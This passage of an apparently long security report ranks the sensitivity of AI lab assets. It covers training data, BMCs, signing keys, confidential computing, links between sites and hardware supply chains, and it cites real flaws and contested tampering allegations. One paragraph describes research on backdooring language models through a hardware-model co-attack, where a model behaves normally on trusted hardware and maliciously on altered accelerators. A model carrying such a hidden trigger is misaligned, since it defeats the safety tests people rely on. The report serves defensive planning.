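| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | How the developer trains those abilities | High |
| Training code | Most of the training recipe in working form | High |
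| Outside packages and build scripts | Little about AI, but perhaps passwords | Low, apart from any passwords |
| Checkpoints | The model itself at that stage | Very high late in the run |
| Test questions and scores | What the unreleased model can do and how to pass its tests | Moderate |

The most revealing items are often very small. A list of 50 data sources and their proportions would fit on one page, but it could save a rival many experiments. The list is an algorithmic insight stored as data, so the laboratory should protect it as it protects its other insights.

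A single rating for "training data" would hide these differences. Guo and Tomlinson recommend working out the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and model weights separately. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) warns policymakers against focusing on one kind of AI data at a time, as they did with training data around 2017 and have done more recently with weights. It lists seven components, including test data and the software interfaces through which data enters and leaves a model.

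### How records and quarantine change the ranking

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, how engineers changed it and which models trained on it. Unlike most defences, they can reduce the harm from a compromise. Suppose a laboratory has trained 20 models since someone began tampering with a supplier's data. When the supplier reports the tampering, the laboratory's records show that only three of the models used the data, so it can keep using the other 17. Without records it would have to suspect all 20, which would make the supplier's data more sensitive.

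Quarantine stops a bad delivery of data from going straight into training. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate, NCSC-NZ and other cyber agencies advise organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until it passes automated tests. Thiergart and colleagues would add human review for the most secure laboratories. Quarantine makes a supplier's delivery less sensitive, but the quarantine system becomes more sensitive because the protection depends on it. Similarly, signing makes the store of approved files less sensitive and the signing key more sensitive.

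An assessor should lower the rating of the supplier's data only for the kinds of tampering that the tests can find. Quarantine can be effective against malicious software hidden in a dataset, but it is much weaker against subtle poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Whether data matters less because it is replaceable

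Developers can sometimes replace lost training data, but this gives little reason to rank data below weights, because a laboratory can back up both. The K2 Team's 21.6 terabytes of training data would be cheap to back up. Without a backup, the data could be difficult to replace, because web pages disappear and many sites now block crawlers. Guo and Tomlinson also note that training data can be expensive to collect, generate and maintain.

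How much a thief gains by stealing training data depends on whether they could get equivalent data elsewhere, which is easy for public web text and much harder for expert-made tasks. If a laboratory paid $200 each for 50,000 tasks, a thief who stole them would save $10 million and the months it takes to find the experts. Like a training recipe, the tasks would stay useful for longer than a stolen model, but only to a thief who can train a model. The best post-training data may therefore be nearly as sensitive as the weights when the potential thief is a state with its own large data centres.

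Being able to replace training data helps least when someone has tampered with it. A laboratory can swap a poisoned file for a clean one in minutes, but any model already trained on the file may need weeks of retraining. When components are ranked by the harm that tampering could do, the filters, graders and build system belong close to the master copy of the weights, because a change to any of them could affect the whole model. A single web page or one contractor's batch of examples can rank much lower.

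## Firmware, management systems and keys inside the data centre

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is the chip used to control the server remotely. An intruder who controlled the BMC could switch off the server's eight accelerators, change the software the server starts with, and keep that access after engineers had wiped the disks. This makes the BMC sensitive, even though it contains nothing about AI and costs far less than the accelerators.

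AI data centres have many cheap parts like this. Some control thousands of machines. Others run beneath the operating system, so ordinary security software can't monitor them and reinstalling the operating system doesn't change them. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. They list management controllers, start-up software, network adapters, accelerators and storage controllers as parts that run firmware.

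### Scope of damage

A component's scope of damage is how much of a data centre someone could affect by compromising that component alone.

The table compares three components at a site with 40,000 accelerators in 5,000 servers. It assumes that an intruder disables everything within reach, each repair takes a technician half an hour at the machine, and 20 technicians work around the clock. An accelerator-hour is worth $2. The training run can continue without one server, but after a site-wide attack it can't restart until every server is back.

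| Compromised component | Accelerators within reach | Share of the site | Time to repair | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 0.0025% | Half an hour | $1 |
| One server's BMC | 8 | 0.02% | Half an hour | $8 |
| Management network that reaches every BMC | 40,000 | 100% | 125 hours | $10 million |

The management network reaches 5,000 times as many servers as one baseboard management controller (BMC), but the loss is more than a million times as large because a technician takes days to get to most of the servers.

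Dividing the management network limits how many servers an intruder can reach. If the laboratory had 50 separate management networks of 100 servers each, an intruder in one of them could disable only 2 per cent of the site, and the technicians could repair the damage in two and a half hours. The division would not help if the intruder gained access to an administrator's account that worked on all 50 networks.

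The number of servers a component controls matters less for theft than for sabotage. The K2 Team's largest model fits on one server, so a thief who could read that server's memory through its BMC would gain little from reaching the other 4,999. An assessor should therefore rate the BMC of a server that holds a complete unreleased model much higher for confidentiality than its 0.02 per cent share of the servers suggests.

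### What each part controls

| Component | Its job | What an intruder could do | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Restarts a server, changes its start-up settings and updates its firmware | Disable the server or make lasting changes beneath the operating system | One server |
| Boot firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Alter the software that loads after it | One server |
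| Accelerator firmware and drivers | Operate the accelerator and divide it among programs | Read or alter weights in its memory | One accelerator or server, or every machine that installs the same update |
| Network fabric manager | Sets the routes between accelerators | Stop a training run or connect jobs that should be separate | Every accelerator on that network |
| Job scheduler | Assigns jobs to servers | Cancel jobs or place a hostile one beside valuable data | Every server in the cluster |
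| Identity system | Verifies people and programs | Act as another user or an administrator | Almost every other system |
| Signing keys | Mark code as approved | Make altered code look approved | Every machine that accepts the key |
| Decryption keys | Make stored weights readable | Read stolen files | Every file encrypted with the key |

Guo and Tomlinson explain that an intruder who compromises a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can alter its boot firmware, and that a customer who rents a whole server may have enough access to do the same. The change can survive a wiped disk, a new drive and a factory reset. A laboratory that responded to a break-in by reinstalling 5,000 operating systems could therefore start its next training run with the intruder still present.

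The job scheduler and identity system matter partly because data centres relax some checks to keep large jobs running quickly. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general security controls to supercomputers. Under this draft, users can reach only the computing servers that the scheduler has assigned to them. They need a second proof of identity to enter the system, but may then move between machines under the same identity without another. The draft also states that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, and suggests private networks instead.

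These are reasonable compromises for speed, but someone who takes over a user's session may reach many machines without another check. The draft is stricter about the management zone, which only administrators may enter. Their route into it should not overlap with the users' route, and the zone has first priority for the most detailed logs.

The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. Many rely on operators inspecting traffic at a boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between accelerators, on networks without inspection points. The foundation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise of one can spread across a cluster. It recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class for systems that control all the others, by isolating it, monitoring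 it where possible and checking firmware suppliers.

The foundation also recommends starting from NIST's high-impact set of protections, which is stricter than the moderate set that Guo and colleagues build on in the supercomputer draft. Their draft adds no guidance of its own on criticality analysis. The high-impact set is the better starting point for a laboratory with valuable unreleased models, since a research supercomputer may hold nothing as valuable.

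Even a well-monitored laboratory may hesitate to act on a warning. Shutting down the example site for a day to investigate would cost $1.92 million in lost computing, and the foundation notes that such costs complicate decisions about containing an intruder. Separate management networks would also help, because the laboratory could examine one group of servers while the others kept running.

### Keys

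A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so limits on outgoing data do not protect it. A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key to read them.

Thiergart and colleagues would keep the keys for the most sensitive weights in a dedicated part of each accelerator that the rest of the server can't read. They also emphasise requiring two authorised people to approve operations that involve these keys. Suppose five people can use a key, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working for an attacker. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that the attacker can use the key is 4.9 per cent. If two must act together, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. However, an intruder who controlled the approval system might be able to forge both approvals.

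Losing a key can be as serious as having it stolen. A laboratory that encrypts ten backups of its weights with the same key would lose all ten if it lost the only copy of that key. It therefore needs to back up the key, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

A laboratory can replace a stolen signing key, but it also has to make every machine reject the old one, and any machine that misses the change will still accept the intruder's code. If accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, the theft of that manufacturer's key could affect every laboratory that uses the same chips.

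### Two flaws from 2025

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that could give a remote attacker full administrative control of a server without a password. On 25 June CISA (2025) added it to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July, which gave federal civilian agencies three weeks to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

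Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. According to the company, an attacker could change firmware, permanently damage hardware or make a server restart endlessly. An attacker who compromised one BMC could spread across the management network and trap thousands of servers in restart loops that operators could stop only by going to the machines. This would be similar to the $10 million case in the table.

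Eclypsium sells products that find such flaws, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. CISA's notice confirms that attackers were exploiting the flaw but does not name them or their victims. The notice is good evidence that attackers target BMCs, but not that anyone has disabled an AI data centre this way.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Containers are packages that keep programs apart on a shared server, and the toolkit lets the programs inside them use GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that exploiting the flaw could give an attacker complete control of the server, including every other customer's data and models. The security company Wiz, which shared details of the flaw, estimated that it affected 37 per cent of cloud environments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity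 at 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia has released a fix.

Wiz's figure measures how common the vulnerable software was, not how many break-ins occurred. The container flaw gives an attacker access to one shared server at a time, while a compromised BMC may also provide a route to the management network. The container flaw could matter even to a laboratory that rents out none of its machines, because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, developers also use virtual environments to isolate AI agents while they run code. In such a laboratory, the same software could be what separates an agent's experiment from the weights on the same server.

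Guo and Tomlinson describe another risk: if software does not properly clear a shared accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. A laboratory can avoid much of this risk by never sharing servers that hold unreleased weights, but some of those servers may then sit idle.

### Faults in GPU memory

Researchers have also shown that a program can cause errors in GPU memory it has no permission to change. It does this through Rowhammer, a fault in which activity in one part of a memory chip changes bits stored in another.

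*GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The faults reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 per cent. If a laboratory checks a model's fingerprint when a server loads it, the check would not detect a fault that occurs after loading, because the stored file would be unchanged.

By April 2026, memory faults could lead to more than damaged models. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) describes GPUBreach, in which University of Toronto researchers used memory faults and flaws in Nvidia's driver to go from running an ordinary GPU program to controlling the whole computer. Nvidia had recommended turning on error correction, which detects and repairs changed bits. In August, a team including three of the same researchers used four models of workstation card to take control of computers with error correction on, according to The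 Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

None of this shows that the same attacks work on the accelerators in the largest data centres. Tom's Hardware reported on separate research in which most of 25 tested GPUs with GDDR6 were vulnerable, but attacks on cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 failed. The K2 Team's H200s use high-bandwidth memory, which differs from all of these types. An assessor has good reason to raise the rating of shared GDDR6 cards now, and to watch for results on high-bandwidth memory before doing the same for H200s.

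### Roots of trust and confidential computing

A hardware root of trust is a small component that nobody can alter after manufacture. When a machine starts, this component checks the boot firmware before letting it run. The firmware then checks the next layer of software, and so on up to the operating system. The machine can also send another computer a signed record of the firmware and software it started, a process called attestation.

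These checks make altered firmware much harder to hide, but they would not have caught the flaw in AMI's BMC software, because the flaw was in the genuine product.

Attestation can also protect keys, because a laboratory's key service could release the key for its weights only to accelerators that prove they are running approved software. This would make ordinary servers less sensitive, but the key service and its list of approved software more sensitive, because someone who added a malicious program to the list could get the key through the normal release process.

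Confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it, reduces the number of parts a laboratory has to trust to keep its weights secret. The table shows which parts it still has to trust. The last column describes the accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5.

| Part | Ordinary server | Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators | Draft SL5 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and administrators | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
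| Protected area in the server's main processor | No separate role | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Accelerator and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| People who can handle the hardware | Trusted | Trusted | Less trusted, because of tamper protection |
| Programs that use the weights | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted only if approved and signed |

Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the main processor. Vendors also do not claim that current commercial designs withstand physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a laboratory that keeps its weights in another company's building. Confidential computing could stop that company's remote administrators from reading the weights, but the laboratory would still depend on guards, locks and staff checks to stop a skilled technician with physical access to the machine.

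Accelerator firmware remains on the trusted list in every column. Thiergart and colleagues explain that it runs the other protections, so anyone able to change it could turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. They would therefore allow only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

Approved programs can also leak data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might extract data by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. One remedy is for the firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to allow only larger programs that have been verified as a whole. They list the practicality of either remedy for training and research as an open question.

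A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the main processor. Laboratories can't add this protection to chips they have already bought, because chipmakers have to include it in the design, which takes years. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but do not know whether suitable accelerators will exist by then.

Confidential computing also does little to protect availability. An intruder who controls a BMC could still switch off a server even if they could not read its memory. A laboratory that adopts confidential computing can lower the BMC's confidentiality rating but should leave its availability rating unchanged.

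### Links between sites

Some training runs need more power or cooling than one site can supply. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated optical fibre to train a model together. They warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic or insert themselves between the sites. An attacker who secretly altered the updates that the sites exchange could change the model at every site.

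A limit on outgoing data works badly here because the link has to carry about as much data as a thief would want to take. If two sites exchanged one full-sized update of the K2 Team's largest model each day, sending the 758 gigabytes would take a steady 70 megabits per second. A thief who could use the whole connection could therefore copy the finished model in a day. Exchanging updates more often would require a faster link.

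Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep each group of machines that handles the most sensitive weights in a single building. Any transfer above the group's limit would have to be made on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, but tentatively suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with daily deliveries of drives.

For other links between secure sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If each device had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, the chance that both did would be 0.25 per cent. Two identical devices could share the same flaw, which would leave the chance at 5 per cent.

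The second device makes the link less reliable, because a failure of either one stops the traffic. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several devices could protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. Until this is settled, a laboratory should treat a link that carries full model updates as being as sensitive as the model itself.

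### Whether a means to an end belongs in the ranking

Someone could object that ranking both the weights and the management network counts the same harm twice, because attackers would target a BMC or a scheduler only to reach the weights.

The objection is right that sensitivity scores should not be added. Suppose that theft of the weights would do 100 units of harm, and that an intruder in the management network would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching them. The intruder could also do 10 units of harm by shutting down servers. The network's sensitivity is then 0.6 × 100 + 10, or 70. Adding this to the 100 for the weights would give 170, although the worst outcome would do only 110 units of harm.

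A component's sensitivity is the difference between what an adversary could do with it and without it. For an adversary who doesn't yet have the weights, the network makes a difference of 70. The compromise test in Section 6601 covers such components for the same reason. An assessor who left them out might protect the weights' storage very well but overlook an easier route to the weights through the machines that use them.

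A component that is sensitive mainly because it gives access to other assets can also lose most of its sensitivity when the laboratory changes its design. If confidential computing reduced the intruder's chance of reaching the weights from 60 to 5 per cent, the network's sensitivity would fall from 70 to 15, while the weights' sensitivity would stay at 100. The assessor should therefore record which assets can be reached through each such component, and rate it again whenever the design changes. A management network that serves only an isolated test cluster may give access to nothing valuable, and can rank near the bottom.

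## The hardware supply chain, power and cooling

Signed firmware and confidential computing work only if the chips they run on do what their maker intended. A laboratory has to take much of this on trust, because a data centre's parts come from companies in many countries. Guo and Tomlinson warn that strong demand for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and created a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain.

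### Altered, defective and unobtainable parts

Supply chain risk covers three dangers. Someone may deliberately alter a part before delivery, perhaps to copy data or cause a failure later. A part may be counterfeit or defective even though nobody was targeting the laboratory. Or the laboratory may be unable to get the part.

The illustrative ratings below show how the order of components changes with the danger.

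| Component | Altered before delivery | Counterfeit or defective | Unobtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Very high, since it handles unencrypted weights | High, since wrong results can spread through a training run | High, since there are few substitutes |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Very high, since it controls a server | Moderate, since the server may fail | Moderate, since it delays new servers |
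| Network cable | Moderate, if it could intercept traffic | Low, since staff can swap it | Low |
| Large transformer | Low for theft, high for sabotage | High, since a failure could cut power to much of the site | Very high, if there is no spare |

A laboratory that buys accelerators from two makers instead of one can still get chips if one maker stops deliveries, but the second maker can also increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each maker has an independent 1 per cent chance of delivering chips that leak weights. If both kinds of chip run the same model, the chance of a leak rises from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent.

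Defective parts are probably the most common of the three problems. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests and can then cause silent data corruption. If one accelerator in 10,000 sometimes gave wrong results, a site with 40,000 would have about four, and a training run across the whole site would use them all. Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to catch such errors. The same measures might reveal some deliberate sabotage, but not a chip altered to copy data while still calculating correctly.

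### From chip design to installation

Designing an accelerator takes a year or longer. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, explain that designers often license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. A flaw in a licensed block could therefore end up in a chip even if the chip's own designers made no mistakes. Designers also depend on specialised software from a few suppliers, such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced during design can remain undetected after the chip is in use, partly because checking a design still takes so much skilled labour.

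A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers through patterned masks, in hundreds of steps. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that one company, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a hypothetical dishonest factory or block vendor that alters a circuit so that it passes its tests when new, then wears out early and introduces errors. The paper does not report a real case.

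The three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026), memory companies and accelerator designers are working so closely on the next generation that it approaches joint design. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a shared base, and TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that processors made in TSMC's Arizona factory still cross the Pacific for packaging, and that nobody makes high-bandwidth memory in the US.

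The maker tests the packaged chips at extreme temperatures and voltages. Other companies mount them on boards, load firmware, build servers and ship them to the data centre.

| Stage | Who could alter the part | Number of suppliers | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's staff; vendors of circuit blocks or design software | Nvidia has most of the market; a few firms sell the main design software | Very little without access to the design |
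| Fabrication | Factory staff and mask makers | TSMC dominates | Little beyond whether the chip works |
| Memory | The memory maker's staff | Three major ones | Capacity, speed and errors, but not hidden circuits |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging staff | Mainly TSMC for leading accelerators | X-rays of a sample may show added or substituted parts |
| Firmware loading | Staff of the chip or server maker; anyone with the signing key | Usually one source per device | Signatures and fingerprints, but not flaws in genuine code |
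| Server assembly | Assembly workers; makers of boards, controllers and cables | Several assemblers, many parts suppliers | Fairly good, if there is a trusted board for comparison |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses and resellers | Many | Serial numbers, seals and the chip's own proof of identity |
| Installation | Technicians and contractors | Many | Good, if trusted staff supervise |

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that laboratories test a sample of accelerators before a delivery is accepted. The tests would confirm that the accelerators block the server from their protected memory, prove their identity correctly and reject unsigned firmware. For critical hardware, they also recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

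Whether inspecting a sample of chips reveals an alteration depends on where in the supply chain it happened. Suppose a laboratory inspects 400 of its 40,000 accelerators. If someone altered 400 of the 40,000 during assembly, the sample has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. If someone altered a single accelerator during shipping, the chance is 1 per cent. An alteration to the design would be in every chip, including those sampled, but the inspectors would have no unaltered chip to compare them with.

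Tests of a model can also miss altered hardware. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) studies a supplier who can change both a model and the accelerator built to run it. The model may behave normally on trusted hardware but maliciously on the altered accelerator. This threat applies mainly to laboratories that give their weights to a supplier of custom chips, since sellers of standard accelerators do not usually receive their customers' models. These laboratories should repeat some of their safety tests on the machines that will serve the model.

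Inspection also requires skilled staff. In *Strengthening ICT Supply Chains*, Regan (2026) reports that more than half of data-centre operators find it hard to attract and keep qualified staff, including people who can assess suppliers. He warns that counterfeit or compromised parts can enter service unnoticed when there are no records of where parts came from.

### Network equipment, power and cooling

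Network switches carry data between accelerators, so an altered switch could copy weights or training updates if the traffic was unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators to encrypt everything they exchange. An altered switch could then still disrupt a training run, but it couldn't read the data. Several companies make Ethernet switches, while InfiniBand equipment comes mainly from Nvidia. A buyer can check the firmware's signature and watch for unexpected connections, but can't easily inspect the chips inside the switch.

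Transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. They contain no model data, and a buyer can test their electrical performance before delivery. Relatively few factories make the largest ones, usually to order. A transformer's monitoring equipment may have a network connection, so it needs a separate sensitivity rating.

Power converters include uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which keep servers running on batteries until generators start. A talk listed by the SANS Institute describes flaws that let researchers take control of a popular UPS and shut down servers remotely. The product was genuine, so a supplier check for implants would not have found these flaws. The researchers also studied cooling equipment, which an attacker could try to use to make a data centre overheat.

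Cooling controllers run pumps, valves and fans according to temperature readings. Several companies make them, but a replacement must work with the rest of the plant, and engineers may need to reprogram it. A buyer can detect false readings, whether from a fault or an attack, by comparing the controller's readings with those of separate thermometers.

Power equipment could also matter for confidentiality. IAPS describes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets such as encryption keys from a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. An altered power converter could take some of these measurements, so the confidentiality rating for power converters should be low rather than zero.

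### Five criteria for ranking parts

An assessor can compare such different equipment by asking whether a part handles unencrypted weights, whether it can communicate outward, how many identical units there are, what could replace it and how long replacement would take. The table gives illustrative answers for a site with 40,000 accelerators in 5,000 servers.

| Component | Handles unencrypted weights | Can communicate outward | Identical units | Substitutes | Replacement time |
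|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Yes | Only through other equipment | 40,000 | Few | Months without spares |
| BMC | Possibly, through the server's memory | Yes, on the management network | 5,000 | Usually a new board | Days with spare servers |
| Network switch | Only if traffic is unencrypted | Yes | Hundreds | Several for Ethernet | Days to months |
| Large transformer | No | Only through its monitoring equipment | A few | Few that fit the site | Often years |
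| UPS | No | Often, through a network card | Dozens | Several | Weeks to months |
| Cooling controller | No | Often, for remote maintenance | Dozens | Several | Days to weeks |

An altered part can steal a model by itself only if it has both access to the weights and a way to send them out. An altered accelerator on an isolated network would need another device or a person to help send them out, which is a good reason to control the connections around it. The use of identical units matters most for sabotage, because the same alteration in thousands of machines could stop them all at once.

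A component's replacement time can matter far more than its price. Suppose a site has four transformers that each supply 10,000 accelerators, with no spare capacity, and an accelerator-hour is worth $2. Losing one transformer would cost $480,000 a day. In recent years, buyers have often waited two years or more for a large transformer, and a two-year outage would cost about $350 million. A spare on site that engineers could install in two weeks would cut the loss to $6.7 million, making each working transformer much less sensitive even though it is just as likely to fail.

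### NIST's supplier inventory

NIST's guide to supply-chain security, SP 800-161, includes a control under which organisations should keep an inventory of their suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the control's text in their draft standard. For each "tier one" supplier (one that sells directly to the organisation), the inventory records the purchase, the product or service, the systems that use it and a criticality level, which should match that of the system the supplier serves.

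A direct supplier may make only a small part of what it sells. A laboratory that bought complete servers would list the server company as a supplier but might leave out TSMC, the memory maker and the developer of the BMC's firmware. It could also buy from two server companies and believe it had a choice of suppliers, although both used the same accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want contracts to extend security requirements to subcontractors, and buyers to investigate suppliers several steps up the supply chain.

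A single criticality level also does not distinguish between the three dangers of alteration, defects and shortage. If a training cluster is highly critical, its cable supplier and its accelerator supplier could receive the same level. A laboratory can correct this by recording a separate level for each danger. It could then inspect accelerators closely, test replacement memory for errors and keep a spare transformer, instead of applying the same checks to every important supplier.

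### The Supermicro allegations

The best-known allegation of hardware tampering concerns Supermicro, an American server company. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had fitted tiny spy chips to Supermicro motherboards used by companies including Apple and Amazon. Apple and Amazon denied it. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) describes an outside investigation that examined the types of motherboard named in the article, as well as boards bought by companies it mentioned, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story, but Fleishman found no news outlet or security researcher who had independently confirmed it.

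Bloomberg published a longer account in February 2021. The security specialist Schneier (2021) quotes Bloomberg's claim in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* that 14 former law-enforcement and intelligence officials knew of federal scrutiny of Supermicro products, including an FBI inquiry that began around 2012. DatacenterDynamics summarises further allegations that the Defense Department found servers sending network data to China in 2010, and that Intel had a similar incident in 2014.

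Supermicro (2021) replied that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about these alleged investigations or told it they had found malicious chips. The company quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm the newly alleged incident. Fortune (2021) criticised the second article's sourcing and noted that a named source had disavowed the first.

The former officials' accounts are some evidence that investigators took the possibility of implants seriously, but an investigation doesn't establish that the implants existed. Neither Bloomberg article produced an altered board that outside specialists could examine. The denials don't completely rule out implants, since Supermicro commissioned the investigation and a sample of boards could miss a few altered ones. Nobody has publicly shown that the implants existed, so an assessor should not count the case as a known attack.

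A more recent case involving Supermicro concerns where servers went after assembly. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a criminal trial involving a co-founder is due in 2027. The allegation is about smuggling and provides no evidence of altered hardware. But if it is proved, it will show that many servers can be diverted after assembly, which is a reason to check who has had custody of a delivery.

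### China's claims about Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed to comply with American export restrictions. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who supposedly said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. An English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* includes the same claim but reports no test of an H20.

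Nvidia denied that its chips had a built-in way to disable them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such a feature would be a permanent weakness and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a co-sponsor. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, though they "never put anything in writing". The company did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's industry association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

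If Foster is right, Nvidia could add location checks, but this would not show that the H20 already had a hidden one. China has published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's denial is not independent proof that there is none. If a law required location checks, a laboratory would have to rate the sensitivity of the system that managed them. If that system could also disable chips, it could be one of the most sensitive in the supply chain, because anyone who controlled it might stop thousands of chips.

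### Undocumented devices in power converters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels for the grid. According to TechCentral, they also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The sources were two unnamed people, who said the devices could let someone bypass firewalls.

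pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US* (2025) could not verify the report, and Reuters could not determine how many units the experts had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". An undocumented radio could be a deliberate backdoor, but it could also be a maintenance feature or a leftover from a shared circuit board. The report does not establish its purpose or show that anyone used it to cause harm.

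A laboratory can still check for hidden radios at low cost by opening a sample of converters, comparing them with their documentation and scanning for radio signals. Disconnecting unnecessary network cards also protects against known software flaws, but it would not stop a hidden cellular radio.

### Would a state bother?

States sometimes tamper with equipment before delivery. In September 2024 thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. A state can therefore supply a target with altered devices on a large scale, but this isn't evidence that anyone has altered an AI accelerator, which is far more complex and usually comes from a well-known maker.

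Sceptics argue that a state has easier ways into a laboratory than an implant. It can recruit an employee, steal a password or use a flaw in genuine firmware, as attackers did with AMI's BMC software. An implant must be planned long before delivery and may end up in the wrong building. Its discovery may also expose copies elsewhere. Even a successful implant needs a way to send data out or receive instructions.

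People who worry about hardware implants argue that implants could survive repairs and reach sites that have closed off easier routes of attack. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all the other protections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most situations but are highly relevant when defending against OC5 attackers, the most capable states.

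The expert evidence is mostly judgement. IAPS consulted 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security and listed hardware tampering as one of three neglected kinds of attack, alongside side channels and the theft of weights. Its examples of hardware at risk include cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips. It considers parts made in China especially risky but says those made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, also lists supply-chain security as a main concern. But the experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks were.

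Both sides could be right about different laboratories. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of getting in through ordinary intrusions and a separate 2 per cent chance through an implant. The total is 21.6 per cent, and eliminating the implant route would reduce it only to 20 per cent. If better security had already cut the chance of an ordinary intrusion to 1 per cent, eliminating the implant route would reduce the total from about 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Most laboratories should therefore fix their easier weaknesses first, but a laboratory aiming for SL5 has to consider implants years ahead, when it chooses its chips.

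A government can also do harm by blocking exports. IAPS calls China's role in supplying some data-centre components a "chokepoint" and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. Moving production would reduce the risk of both tampering and an export ban, but it could worsen shortages while new factories are built.

### Shortages

The immediate bottleneck is not always the company with the largest market share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. They could have bought more processors by outbidding other customers, but there was almost no spare packaging capacity or memory. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on growth, although a disaster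 at TSMC's processor factories could have done more damage.

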